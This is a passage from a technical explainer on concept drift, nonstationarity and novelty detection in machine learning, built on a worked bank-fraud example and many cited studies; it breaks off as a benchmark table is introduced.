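There is also a limit to how fast a rule can change before learning becomes impossible. If it alternates at random between "everything is fraud" and "nothing is fraud" after every example, past examples are useless. For slow, continual change, Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, proved that a learner can keep its probability of error at ε if successive rules disagree on no more than a fraction

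constant × ε² / (d ln(1/ε))

of inputs, where d measures the flexibility of the family of rules. Halving the target error cuts the permitted speed of drift to less than a quarter.

**Gradual drift** is a period in which the old and new rules both apply and the new one applies more and more often. The reader of property news, for instance, might go back to articles about flats for a while before losing interest in them. The names are inconsistent here too. Webb and colleagues call this pattern probabilistic drift, and use "gradual" for any drift that proceeds in small steps. They write the distribution during the transition as a mixture,

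P_t = (1 − f) P_old + f P_new

where f rises from 0 to 1. If the fraud rate for type A is 0.1 under the old rule and 0.7 under the new one, the rate during the transition is 0.1 + 0.6f. It passes 0.5 when f reaches two-thirds, and until then retraining would improve the probabilities without changing any answers. Old examples keep part of their value throughout, because some new payments still follow the old rule. If each payment follows one rule or the other at random, the bank sees only a rising fraud rate and cannot distinguish gradual from incremental drift. If the rules alternate week by week, it would do better to keep a model for each.

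In **recurring drift**, an earlier rule returns, and training on a short window of recent data can then be worse than using no window. Suppose P(fraud|A) is 0.7 every December and 0.1 in other months. A classifier retrained on December's payments would flag every payment in January, and 80% of its answers would be wrong. The bank should store the old model or the old data. FLORA3, one of Widmer and Kubat's programs, stored earlier descriptions of the category. When it detected a possible change, it tested them against the current window before learning a new description from scratch. In *Tracking Context Changes Through Meta-Learning*, Widmer (1997) developed programs that learned to recognise the current context, and reported substantial gains in accuracy over ordinary learning when contexts changed. If the rule changes on fixed dates, as in the December example, the bank can switch models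 by the calendar.

Some changes are too short to justify adaptation. Webb and colleagues use "blip drift" for a brief run of examples from a different distribution, such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday, a day of heavy discounts. A system that adapts to the blip may lose accuracy afterwards unless it restores the old model. In its first hours, however, a blip looks the same as a lasting abrupt drift.

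### Measuring a drift

Whether a change counts as abrupt, or as major, depends on a threshold that someone has to choose. Webb and colleagues therefore prefer numerical measures. All of them start from a distance D(t,u) between the distributions at times t and u:

- Magnitude is D(t,u), the distance between the start and the end.
- Duration is u − t.
- Path length is the total distance covered on the way, added up over ever smaller steps.
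- Rate is the speed of change at a given moment. Its average is path length divided by duration.

Distance can be measured as the change in P(fraud|A). If that probability climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 over six months and falls back to 0.1 over the next six, the drift has a duration of 12 months, a path length of 1.2 and an average rate of 0.1 a month. Its magnitude is zero, so an analyst who compared only the start and end of the year would find no drift.

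Webb and colleagues suggest that the response to drift should depend on its magnitude. After a minor abrupt drift they suggest refining the old model, but after a major one it may be best to start afresh. They also tested how learning methods recover from drift, using 100 artificial data streams. Each stream had five inputs, each with three possible values, and each of the 243 possible combinations belonged to one of three classes. After 100,000 examples they changed the class of a chosen share of the combinations, and used that share as the magnitude of the drift.

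A larger change always caused a larger immediate jump in error, but it did not always take longer to overcome. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that cannot detect drift, took longer to recover from larger changes. Several decision-tree methods took the same time regardless of the size of the change. One method with a drift detector recovered much faster when every combination had changed than when half or three-quarters had. This may be because a total change triggers the detector sooner, so the method discards its old model at once. Webb and colleagues did not investigate the cause or test neural networks.

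Distance is also a poor guide to the benefit of retraining. A rise in P(fraud|A) from 0.1 to 0.3 is twice as large as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but only the smaller rise changes the best answer, so retraining would lower the error by 0.08 after that rise and would not lower it after the larger one.

Nobody can observe a distribution at a single instant, so *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) estimates the average distribution in each of two intervals and measures the distance between them, separately for P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y). The result depends on the intervals chosen. If fraud rose and fell in the same way in two calendar years, comparing the years would show no drift, but comparing months within either year would.

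### Drift as dependence on time

The dependence on when data are collected is also a problem for defining drift. Under one common definition, a sample has drift if two of its examples came from different distributions. Suppose that P(fraud|A) is 0.7 every night and 0.1 every day. A bank that samples one payment at noon each day would have no drift in its data, while a bank that samples every hour would have plenty, although both observe the same process over the same period. Hinder and colleagues point out this flaw in their 2023 survey.

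To fix this, they treat the time of an observation as a random variable, T. A drift process then consists of a distribution P_T, which gives the chance of observing an example at each time, and a data distribution for each time. There is drift if two times drawn at random from P_T have a positive probability of having different data distributions. The two banks may still reach different verdicts, but the definition now makes clear that this is because their distributions P_T differ. Differences that occur only at times when nobody would ever observe an example do not count as drift.

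Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, this is equivalent to a simpler statement. There is no drift exactly when the data and the time are statistically independent:

no drift: (X,Y) ⊥ T

no real drift: Y ⊥ T | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The second line, which comes from the 2023 survey, means that once the input is known, the label gives no further information about when the example occurred. (The survey's own sentence attaches this condition to real drift rather than to its absence, evidently by mistake.)

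In the fraud example, suppose half the payments were made before P(fraud|A) rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and half were made after. A type A payment is equally likely to come from either half, but if it is fraudulent, the probability that it came from the later half is 0.7/(0.1 + 0.7), or 7/8. Learning the label changes the probability that the payment is late, so there is real drift. A fraudulent type B payment is still equally likely to be early or late, which shows that the drift is confined to type A.

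Hinder, Artelt and Hammer also proved that drift is equivalent to a change in the optimal model between two sets of times. This is consistent with the case in which fraud rose to 0.3 and the best answers stayed the same. Their optimal model represents the whole distribution, so its probabilities have to change even if the most likely answers do not. They also showed that every drift over a continuous stretch of time has a change point, a moment before and after which the average distributions differ. The change need not be abrupt, and under a steady incremental drift almost any moment would be a change point.

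### When an unrecorded variable changes

Sometimes P(Y|X) changes only because X is incomplete. Widmer and Kubat describe a program that learned when to move work between computers in a cluster. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, but the program received only the lengths of the queues for processors and disks. When the kind of work changed, the correct answer for the same queue lengths changed too.

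With H for the hidden variable, the rule that the network can learn is an average:

P(Y|X) = Σₕ P(Y|X, H = h) P(H = h|X)

P(Y|X) can therefore change while P(Y|X,H) stays constant, if some values of H become more common. Webb and colleagues describe how chips that allow contactless payment changed the kinds of card fraud that were possible, and how the new frauds spread as more customers received the new cards. Suppose that type A payments have a fraud rate of 0.1 with old cards and 0.7 with new ones, and that the bank doesn't record the kind of card. P(fraud|A) is 0.3 when a third of type A payments come from new cards and 0.7 when all of them do. So the two cases of concept drift in the table above could be two stages in the replacement of cards, with each kind of card keeping the same fraud rate.

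Recording the kind of card would turn the concept drift into covariate shift and reduce error more than retraining would. When P(fraud|A) is 0.3, no classifier that receives only the payment type can have an error below 0.32. A classifier that also receives the kind of card can flag type A payments only when they come from new cards, which gives an error of 0.80 × (⅔ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.3) + 0.08, or about 0.21. Adding the kind of card counts as rebuilding because it changes the inputs.

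The bank can use the condition Y ⊥ T | X to look for such a variable, H. If the label depends on time given X but not given X and H, then H accounts for the drift. The date would pass this test trivially, but it is a poor input for lasting changes because the network has no training examples from future dates. The month is more useful because the same months recur each year. If the bank cannot identify or measure the hidden variable, it has to retrain on recent data, and repeat this as the variable keeps changing.

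### When someone changes the rule by decree

Sometimes the bank knows the new rule without having to infer it from new labels, because a legislator, a regulator or the bank itself wrote it. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) calls this rule-induced concept shift. Suppose a policy defines a payment as suspicious if it exceeds 5,000, and a new version lowers the threshold to 3,000. A payment of 4,000 made last year now has the wrong label, although the payment itself has not changed.

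The bank does not need to wait for errors or for new labels in this situation. It can apply the new definition to its old records. If Q_old and Q_new are the two definitions, the only labels that change are those of the records z for which

Q_old(z) ≠ Q_new(z)

which here means payments above 3,000 and up to 5,000. Everything else in the archive remains valid, so discarding old data, which is sensible after an abrupt drift of unknown form, would be a waste. In the terms used here this too is rebuilding, since the labelling scheme changes, even if the network keeps its inputs and outputs.

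According to Lamaakal, a network is useful even when the rule is available as a program, because running the full rule can require long payment histories, outside services or manual checks that are too slow or expensive at the moment of prediction. The network serves as a fast approximation of the rule.

For the same reason, relabelling a whole archive can take a lot of work. Lamaakal's method compares the two definitions, uses records of how each old label was produced to find those that the revision could affect, and relabels only those. It refers ambiguous cases to people, then updates the network on the new labels and some unaffected examples so that the network retains what is still correct. On a benchmark of financial, demographic, cybersecurity and graph data, the method reached 92.3% accuracy while reprocessing 14.7% of the old records. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared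 with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. Saving 14 minutes matters little to a bank that revises its policy once a year, so the simpler procedure of relabelling everything seems preferable unless the archive is very large, the rule is slow to run or revisions are frequent.

Labels can be recomputed only if the old records contain the data that the new rule needs. In another of Lamaakal's examples, a revised policy combines a lower threshold with a mismatch between the customer and the device. A bank that never stored device data could not apply this policy to last year's payments. People may also change their behavior in response to a new rule. Webb and colleagues cite tax law, where an amendment changes which taxpayers count as compliant. A tax authority could relabel its old returns correctly under the new law, but taxpayers might then rearrange their affairs, and the old returns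 would no longer reflect the mix of cases it receives.

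## Nonstationarity: what the statistical term means and why it is not concept drift

Nonstationarity in the statistical sense is different from concept drift. A process can be nonstationary while the rule linking inputs to answers stays fixed, and it can be stationary while the rule keeps changing, although the second claim takes more care to state. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026), for example, describes data streams whose generating process is nonstationary and says that people commonly call this concept drift.

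### Strict and weak stationarity

A random process is a sequence of random quantities, one for each point in time. Running it once produces one history, which statisticians call a path. A share index has only one actual history, but a random process that models it also covers the other histories that could have happened, and stationarity is a property of all of them together.

A process is strictly stationary if, for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift s,

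X(t₁), …, X(tₙ) and X(t₁+s), …, X(tₙ+s) have the same joint distribution

For example, the chance of three rises in a row has to be the same every week. Each X can also be an input paired with an answer, as in the fraud data.

For everyday use, Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* recommends a weaker condition, called weak stationarity. The mean and variance must be constant, and the covariance between two values may depend only on the time between them. Suppose independent values come from a coin toss (+1 or −1) on odd days and from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 on even days. The mean is always 0 and the variance always 1, so the process is weakly stationary. It is not strictly stationary, because the shape of the distribution alternates.

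The stationarity assumption behind a network's test score is different again, because it concerns single examples and makes no demand on longer sequences.

### Dependence, mixing and ergodicity

Stationary data need not be independent, and independent data need not be stationary. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) accordingly treats dependence over time and nonstationarity as separate violations of the usual assumptions. Independent daily measurements whose mean rises every day are nonstationary. The opposite case is a process such as

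X(t) = 0.9 X(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is fresh noise with mean zero and constant variance. Once this process has run for a long time it is stationary, although each value resembles the one before. Because of this dependence, 1,900 values determine the mean only about as precisely as 100 independent ones would.

The correlation between values k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. A process is called mixing if its distant parts become nearly independent in this way. Theorists have used mixing to prove that learning works much the same on dependent data as on independent data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) object in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* that such results usually need an unlimited stretch of time, which limits their practical value.

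A process is ergodic if the average along one history approaches the average over all possible histories. Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Before the draw, every toss has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, so the process is stationary. But the share of heads in any one history approaches 0.9 or 0.1, so the process is not ergodic. Predicting the drawn coin's next toss therefore requires the share of heads in its own history rather than the average over the bag.

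### A random walk is nonstationary, but its rule never changes

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a fresh random step:

y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t+1)

The steps are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Their variances add up, so after h steps the variance is hσ², as *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) derives. After 100 steps the standard deviation is ten times as large as after one. The process is nonstationary by either definition.

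If today's value is the input and tomorrow's value is the answer, then for an input x the answer has mean x and variance σ² on any date. The best forecast is always that tomorrow's value will equal today's, with a typical error of σ. Only P(X) changes, so this is covariate shift without concept drift.

A neural network can still fail on such data, because the values move outside the range on which it trained. However long the training period, a random walk has about a 50% chance of setting a new high in the next period of equal length, and the same chance of setting a new low. *Time Series Forecasting Using LSTM Networks* (2020) shows this problem on a steadily rising series. An LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, trained on values between 0 and 0.5 and then failed to forecast values much above 0.5.

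Retraining on recent values would help only until the series left the new range too. The lasting remedy is to difference the inputs, replacing each value with its change from the previous one. The network forecasts the next change, and the program adds this forecast to the last value. The changes in a random walk have the same distribution at all times, so they never leave the training range permanently. *Stationarity and differencing*, a section of a forecasting textbook, gives the example of the Dow Jones share index over 292 days. The index is nonstationary, but its daily changes look like uncorrelated noise.

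If the changes are pure noise, differencing will not make them predictable. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) compares a simple network with the last-value forecast. On raw index levels, the mean absolute error was about 0.216 for the network and 0.213 for the last-value forecast. The R² of about 0.987 would normally suggest an excellent model, but here it reflected only how close each value is to the one before. When trained on returns, a form of differenced data, the network learned to forecast almost no change. Fractional differencing, a compromise that removes most of the persistence but keeps some dependence on older values, left the network more information to use.

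The last-value forecast is thus the natural benchmark for any network on such data, and *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) uses it to assess large pretrained forecasting models. It also warns about the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, a popular measure of success. Within a single day of a random walk, a forecaster that always predicts a return to the mean gets a positive rank correlation on average, although it has no skill.

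### A stationary process whose rule keeps changing

Hinder and colleagues construct the opposite case with an artificial "teacher" that labels data. In two dimensions, each input is a random point in a square centred on zero. The teacher is a line through the centre that labels points on one side 1 and points on the other side 0. Every N steps, a new, unrelated random line replaces the old one.

A network that has learned the current line perfectly will be right only half the time, on average, after the next redraw. This is abrupt concept drift, repeated endlessly. Yet the joint distribution of input and label is the same at every step. Averaged over the lines the teacher might be using at step 1,000, a given point is as likely to be labeled 1 as 0, and the same is true at step 5,000.

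Stationarity guarantees that any fixed classifier has the same expected accuracy at every step, but this is of little use here because that accuracy is 50%. If engineers trained a network on data pooled from many teachers, they would measure about 50% accuracy on later data and see about the same in deployment. They could do far better by having the network learn each line in turn, provided that N is large enough for the line to still apply after the network has learned it.

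A simpler example has no inputs. A quantity starts at +1 or −1 and switches sign once, at a random moment between time 0 and time 1. If both starting values are equally likely, then at every moment half of the possible histories are at +1 and half at −1, and the process is stationary. If 90% of histories start at +1, that share falls steadily to 10%, and the process is nonstationary, even though every history contains exactly one jump in both cases.

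Hinder and colleagues conclude that drift is "path-wise", meaning it is a property of one history. Stationarity is defined by comparing two times across all possible histories, so opposite changes in different histories can cancel out.

Experiments by Hinder and colleagues support this. A change detector located the jump in the sign-switching example to within two samples, whether or not the process was stationary. Two standard stationarity tests also gave similar results for the stationary and nonstationary versions. The detector distinguished the versions only when it was given single observations from many separate histories, and it then raised an alarm only for the nonstationary process.

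### Whether the two are equivalent

Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue instead that nonstationarity in time series is equivalent to concept drift in data streams. They define concept drift as an unforeseeable change in P(X,Y), and they call a series nonstationary if the distribution of a window of consecutive observations depends on when the window starts. They point out that if the window contains a single observation, this becomes the condition for drift.

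They use "drift" in the broad sense, so the random walk does not contradict their claim, but their own examples do. They write that hotter summers and cooler winters are not drift, because everyone can foresee them, and that a predictable upward trend cannot be drift either. But series with seasons or trends are nonstationary under their definition, so drift and nonstationarity are not equivalent if drift must be unforeseeable. Dropping that requirement would make the summers and winters count as drift.

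A change in the distribution of single observations shows that a process is nonstationary, but a process can also be nonstationary without such a change. For example, suppose fair coin tosses are independent for a year, after which each toss repeats the previous result with a probability of 0.9. Every toss still has an even chance of landing heads, so the distribution of single tosses stays the same, but the distribution of pairs of consecutive tosses changes. A forecaster who uses the previous toss as an input would call this concept drift, while one who ignores it would see no change.

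Hinder and colleagues' argument also has a gap. They call a process stationary if the distribution at each single time is constant, which is a weaker condition than strict stationarity. The teacher example fails the strict definition when the teacher is redrawn at fixed times. Steps N and N+1 share a teacher, while steps N−1 and N do not, so the joint distribution of two neighbouring examples depends on when they occur. If the teacher instead changes with probability 1/N at every step, the process is strictly stationary and the rule still changes repeatedly. The sign-switching example is already strictly stationary when both starting values are equally likely, because the probability that two moments have opposite signs equals the time between them.

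Hinder and colleagues suggest that weak stationarity might suit some cases better. It would not help with the teacher, because every line gives half the square the label 1. Labels at different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and even the version with fixed redraw times is weakly stationary.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to treat the current rule as random or as given. If the teacher's line is treated as random, all examples have the same distribution, but examples from the same period are dependent because they share a line. If the line is treated as given, the examples are independent, but their distribution changes whenever the line is redrawn. The network fails in the same way under both descriptions, but the broken assumption is independence in the first and identical distribution in the second.

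Read (2018) argues in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* that drift always implies dependence over time. The proof relies on the same choice, since it treats the current concept as a random variable that depends on the previous one. That is reasonable if nobody knows when the change will come. But if a law changes the rule on a date known in advance, the payments before and after that date can be independent and follow different distributions.

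Drift and nonstationarity are equivalent when the data come from many independent histories. For example, a company with thousands of separate machines of one type could take a single reading from each at a random time. Hinder and colleagues prove that such a sample has drift exactly when the process is nonstationary, ignoring times that have no chance of being sampled. Their earlier theorem linking the two ideas, published in 2019, also compares distributions over all histories. But a bank has only one history of payments, and it needs a network that works in that history.

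For this situation, Hinder and colleagues propose "consistency" as a replacement for stationarity. An analyst first chooses a family of models and a loss function. A history is consistent if cutting it into windows and fitting a separate model to each window gives no lower total loss than the best single model:

Σ over windows (lowest loss within the window) = lowest loss of one model over the whole history

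The teacher's history is inconsistent for linear classifiers because the best line differs between periods. In the fraud example, consistency depends on the loss. When P(fraud|A) rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the best labels stayed the same, so the history is consistent under zero-one loss. It is inconsistent under cross-entropy because the best probabilities changed.

Consistency is more relevant than stationarity to whether one model can keep working without retraining. It is harder to test, because models fitted to short windows of noisy data almost always fit better by chance. Hinder and colleagues fit one model to the whole history, average its errors over short stretches and look for remaining structure. On artificial signals, their method was the only one of six that could detect a shift in the timing of a cycle. However, they had given it a family of models well suited to cycles, and an analyst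 with real data may not know which family to choose. They also say it remains unclear how much trouble the mismatch between stationarity and drift causes.

### Seasonality, trend and regime switching

**Seasonality** is a pattern that repeats on fixed dates or at fixed times. It makes a series nonstationary because the distribution in December, for example, differs from the one in June. Cycles of irregular length do not make a series nonstationary. *Stationarity and differencing* gives the example of Canadian lynx, whose numbers rise until food runs short and then collapse. The series is stationary because nobody can predict far in advance which years will have peaks.

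A regular cycle can be stationary if its starting point is random. Hinder and colleagues use a sine wave that is equally likely to start anywhere in its cycle. At any fixed time every phase is equally likely, so the process is stationary. Yet two observations are almost always enough to work out the starting point and predict every later value. We can therefore infer little from stationarity about whether a network can learn a cycle.

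The usual remedy for seasonality is to add time features, such as the month or the hour, to the inputs. In *Black-Mamba*, Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026) separate "explained" variation, which disappears once the inputs include the right information, from true drift, which remains. They give daily and weekly cycles as examples of explained variation, whereas Gower-Winter and colleagues count the difference between workdays and weekends in public transport as recurring drift. Both can be right, because the day of the week is a hidden variable for any network that does not receive it as an input.

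The alternative is seasonal differencing, which subtracts the value from the same season a year earlier, y(t) − y(t−12) for monthly data. According to Penn State's *Seasonal Models*, this also removes a seasonal pattern that changes over time like a random walk, which fixed month inputs could not capture. A series that also has a trend may need ordinary differencing. Retraining on a short window is a poor response to seasonality, as it is to any recurring drift.

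**Trend** calls for different treatment depending on its source. Some series fluctuate around a fixed line, y(t) = a + bt + e(t), and return to it after every shock. Others, like a random walk with an average step above zero, never make up for a shock. Differencing suits the random walk. Applied to the fixed line, it gives

y(t) − y(t−1) = b + e(t) − e(t−1)

which removes the trend but doubles the variance of the noise. Subtracting an estimate of the line avoids this.

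Statistical tests can help tell the two apart, but they sometimes conflict. The null hypothesis is that the series needs differencing in the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, and that it does not in the KPSS test. *Do Stationarity Transformations Actually Improve Time Series Forecasts?* (2026) compares the options on several kinds of simulated process, using five families of forecasting models. Testing first gave better results than always differencing, which was better than leaving the data alone. With enough held-out data, choosing the option that forecast those data best was better still. Older evidence on neural networks is mixed. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) cites a 2005 study in which removing seasonality and trend helped, and a 2000 study that found differencing unnecessary.

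All these remedies work only if the relationship between the transformed inputs and the answer is stable. If the trend is in P(Y|X), as in the incremental drift of fraud rates, differencing the inputs does not remove it. The bank then needs a shorter window of training data or a learner that updates continually.

**Regime switching** means the process moves between a few recurring states. Suppose P(fraud|A) is 0.1 in quiet months and 0.7 in bad ones, and each month has a 10% chance of switching state. In the long run half the months are bad, and the process is stationary. If a network is trained on many months of data and its inputs don't indicate the current state, it learns the average rate of 0.4, classifies every type A payment as legitimate, and is wrong on 40% of them.

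If labels arrive quickly enough, the bank can add last month's fraud rate to the inputs. After a quiet month, the probability of fraud is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16, so the best answer is "legitimate". After a bad month, it is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64, so the best answer is "fraud". The average error on type A payments drops to 26%, compared with 20% for a bank that always knew the current state. Retraining every month on last month's payments would produce the same answers with more work. Read similarly observes that there is no technical difference between modelling hidden states and tracking concepts.

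This works only if the states recur and the training data include all of them. The teacher never returns to an old line, so learning from it requires a short window or continual updating. Read favours continual updating, in which each new example adjusts the existing weights, over discarding the model whenever a detector raises an alarm. The advantage is clearest when each new rule resembles the last, as in incremental drift. If the teacher's line is completely redrawn, the old weights contain no useful information about the new line. Updating also helps little when the rule hardly changes, as Soriano and colleagues found on most of their real forecasting benchmarks.

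### Data that change during training

Researchers who study how networks learn also use "nonstationarity" for data or targets that change during training. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) count both growing datasets and reinforcement learning as examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the rewards its actions earn. As the program improves, it reaches new situations, and its training targets change too.

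A program's observations can change while the world outside it stays stable. Read and Žliobaitė give the example of a self-driving car that speeds up. Its future observations will be different, but the physics of the road will not, so they do not count this as concept drift.

In this usage, the term concerns how training on a sequence of different datasets affects the network itself. Early training can leave a network worse at a later task than one that starts from random weights, which Lyle and colleagues call primacy bias. It can also reduce the network's ability to learn anything new. A bank that retrains by continuing from its old weights exposes the network to this kind of nonstationarity, even if the fraudsters changed their methods only once.

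## Novelty: inputs and classes the network has never seen

So far, every payment has belonged to a class that the network has an output for. Novelty includes payments from classes that have no output, and retraining on newer data with the same set of labels will not enable the network to classify them correctly. It also includes unfamiliar members of familiar classes, where retraining often works.

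### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier computes a score s for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1, which leaves nothing for an unknown class. If the fraud network gives a payment a score of 2 for fraud and −1 for legitimate, the probability of fraud is e²/(e² + e⁻¹), or about 95%. Any input with these scores gets the same probability, whether it is a typical stolen-card purchase or a payment unlike anything in the training data. Strange inputs don't reliably get similar scores for both classes, because training controls the scores only around the training examples. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) notes that networks can be highly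 confident even about nonsensical inputs.

Suppose 10% of payments now belong to a new type C, in which a swindler tricks a customer into sending money. Nobody has stolen a card, so the bank treats these payments as a third class, "scam", and wants to phone the customer instead of blocking the card. Types A and B share the other 90% in the old proportions, with the old fraud rates. The classifier is wrong on 16% of them, as before, and on every type C payment. Its error is 0.90 × 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.244. Retraining with two outputs cannot remove the 0.10, because both outputs are wrong for a scam. With a third output, and inputs that identify type C, the error could fall to 0.144.

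The bank could have included an output for "anything else" from the start. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) tests this idea, called a "garbage class", on human action recognition. But training such an output requires examples, so the bank would have had to guess what future novelties would look like. Some methods generate artificial examples near the edges of the known classes, but these are also guesses.

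Open-set recognition is the task of classifying inputs from known classes while detecting inputs from unknown ones. "Out-of-distribution detection" often means the same thing. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (2026) points out that most open-set methods stop at the label "unknown" and do not create a new class. Researchers who study data streams call the emergence of new classes "concept evolution". *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* by Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) treats a class as novel until someone retrains the model and adds the class to the known ones.

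### A new class or a new member of an old one

The tiger in the earlier example was a new member of an old class, "animal". If the network's only classes had been "dog" and "chicken", the tiger would have belonged to a new class. Liu and colleagues say the choice depends on the application.

The bank could instead have counted scams as fraud. If the old classifier classified them all as legitimate, its error would still be 0.244, but retraining with the same two outputs could now reduce it to 0.144. However, the network could then no longer separate the customers to phone from the cards to block. So for the same payments, the bank may need to retrain the network or rebuild it, depending on how it defines its classes.

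Unusual inputs are not always novel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's but familiar to anyone who has seen the payroll. An input that occurs only once may be novel and still not justify a new class, because there will never be a second example to recognise.

### Novelty in the world, in the inputs and for the system

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define novelty at three levels. A state of the world is a *world novelty* if it differs enough from every state encountered so far:

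min over past states w of D(w, w_new) > δ

D is a measure of dissimilarity and δ a threshold, and both depend on the task. An *observation novelty* meets the same kind of condition after the sensors and preprocessing have turned the world into inputs. An *agent novelty* is an input that the system either cannot match to any of its internal states or assigns to a special state for novel inputs. In the fraud example, the levels combine like this:

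| Case | New in the world | New in the inputs | System flags it | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams look unusual, and a detector flags them | yes | yes | yes | unanimous |
| The same scams get the label "fraud" at 95% | yes | yes | no | ignored |
| The recorded inputs make scams look like type A | yes | no | no | imperceptible |
| A faulty terminal garbles an ordinary payment | no | yes | yes | faux |

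A standard classifier has no output for novelty, so without a detector it assigns every novel input to a known class. Neither a detector nor a third output helps when novel cases look the same as familiar ones. If scams look like type A payments, then 82% of all payments appear to be type A, and the scams, which are 10% of all payments, make up about 12% of that group. "Legitimate" is still the best answer for every payment in the group, so the bank needs another input feature before a new output can help.

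The framework also measures how much novelty harms performance. It uses regret, which is the loss from the action taken minus the loss from the best action. Boult and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a simulated task in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They gave a near-optimal program false values for the simulation's physics. Reasonable errors in gravity or the length of the pole made its predictions wrong but did not impair its performance. An unexpected sideways force on the cart did impair it, because the force changed which push was best. Novelty that causes little or no regret is "managed", and the program can safely ignore it.

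Regret also depends on what the comparison assumes. Someone with full knowledge would have phoned the customer about the imperceptible scams, so there is regret relative to the world but none relative to the inputs, since no classifier could have done better with them. Boult and colleagues call novelty "nuisance novelty" when the two measures of regret disagree in this way. Here the problem is in the inputs, so retraining cannot correct it.

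The definitions are precise, but what counts as novel depends heavily on the choice of D and δ. Only someone with access to the true states of the world can be certain that a world novelty has occurred.

### Whether novelty is a kind of drift

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* uses "concept drift" in a broad sense, under which a new class must also count as drift. Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, also calls a new class a case of concept drift because it changes P(X). Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, allow "virtual drift" to introduce new labels as long as earlier examples keep their classification. By contrast, Oliveira and colleagues list concept drift and concept evolution as separate problems. Liu and colleagues define novelty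 as a change that the usual types of data shift don't cover.

The condition Cossu and colleagues set is more useful than the name. If scams form a new type C, P(Y|X) for types A and B is unchanged and every old example is still correct. This is novelty without concept drift in the narrow sense, so the bank should keep its archive. If scams instead appear among type A payments, they change the class probabilities for a familiar input. This is both novelty and concept drift, and the old type A examples no longer give the right rates.

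Komorniczak adds that monitors of a classifier's errors will miss a new class until someone adapts the classifier, but this holds only while the new class has no labels. Once investigators can record "scam" as the true answer, the measured error rises from 0.16 to 0.244, and an ordinary error monitor can detect the increase. In Komorniczak's tests on artificial streams, new classes were harder to detect without labels than drift in the existing classes, especially when the new class made up a small share of the data.

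*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses "novelty" more broadly still, to mean any sudden, lasting and unanticipated change in what a program observes or in the effects of its actions. One of its examples is a road-crossing video game in which the cars become invisible. A change in the effects of actions is closer to concept drift than to a new class.

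### How detectors score an input

Most detectors work on a network that is already trained. They compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

**Confidence**, the highest softmax probability, is the simplest score. It depends only on the differences between class scores, so class scores of 2 and −1 give the same confidence, 95%, as 12 and 9 or −8 and −11.

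**Energy** uses the size of the scores as well:

energy = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The three pairs of scores have energies of about −2.0, −12.0 and 8.0. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy because training raises the score of the correct class, so high energy suggests novelty. But cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, and ordinary training doesn't force unfamiliar inputs to have high energy.

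**Distance** scores use the numbers that the network computes in a hidden layer, usually the last one before the output. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from this vector z to the nearest class average μⱼ:

distance² = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

The covariance matrix C describes how much the vectors normally vary in each direction, so a deviation of 3 units counts for more where the usual spread is 1 than where it is 3. Yahiaoui and colleagues warn that this score assumes each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have a similar shape. Nearest-neighbour scores avoid these assumptions by measuring the distance to individual training examples, but the system must then store and search those examples.

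As a compromise, Yahiaoui and colleagues divide each class into clusters and record the highest and lowest value of each monitored quantity within each cluster. These ranges define a box for each cluster. One version of their score counts how many of a new input's values fall outside the best-fitting box for the predicted class. The boxes take little memory and are easy to update. None of these scores can recover a difference between classes that the monitored layers have discarded.

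### What the benchmarks show

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a hard test built from mistakes in ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. It uses 655 validation images that belong to none of the classes, such as a freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". Each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of the ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of the 655 images that were wrongly accepted for three networks, from an older one (ResNet50) to one with 6.7 billion weights (DINOv3-7B).

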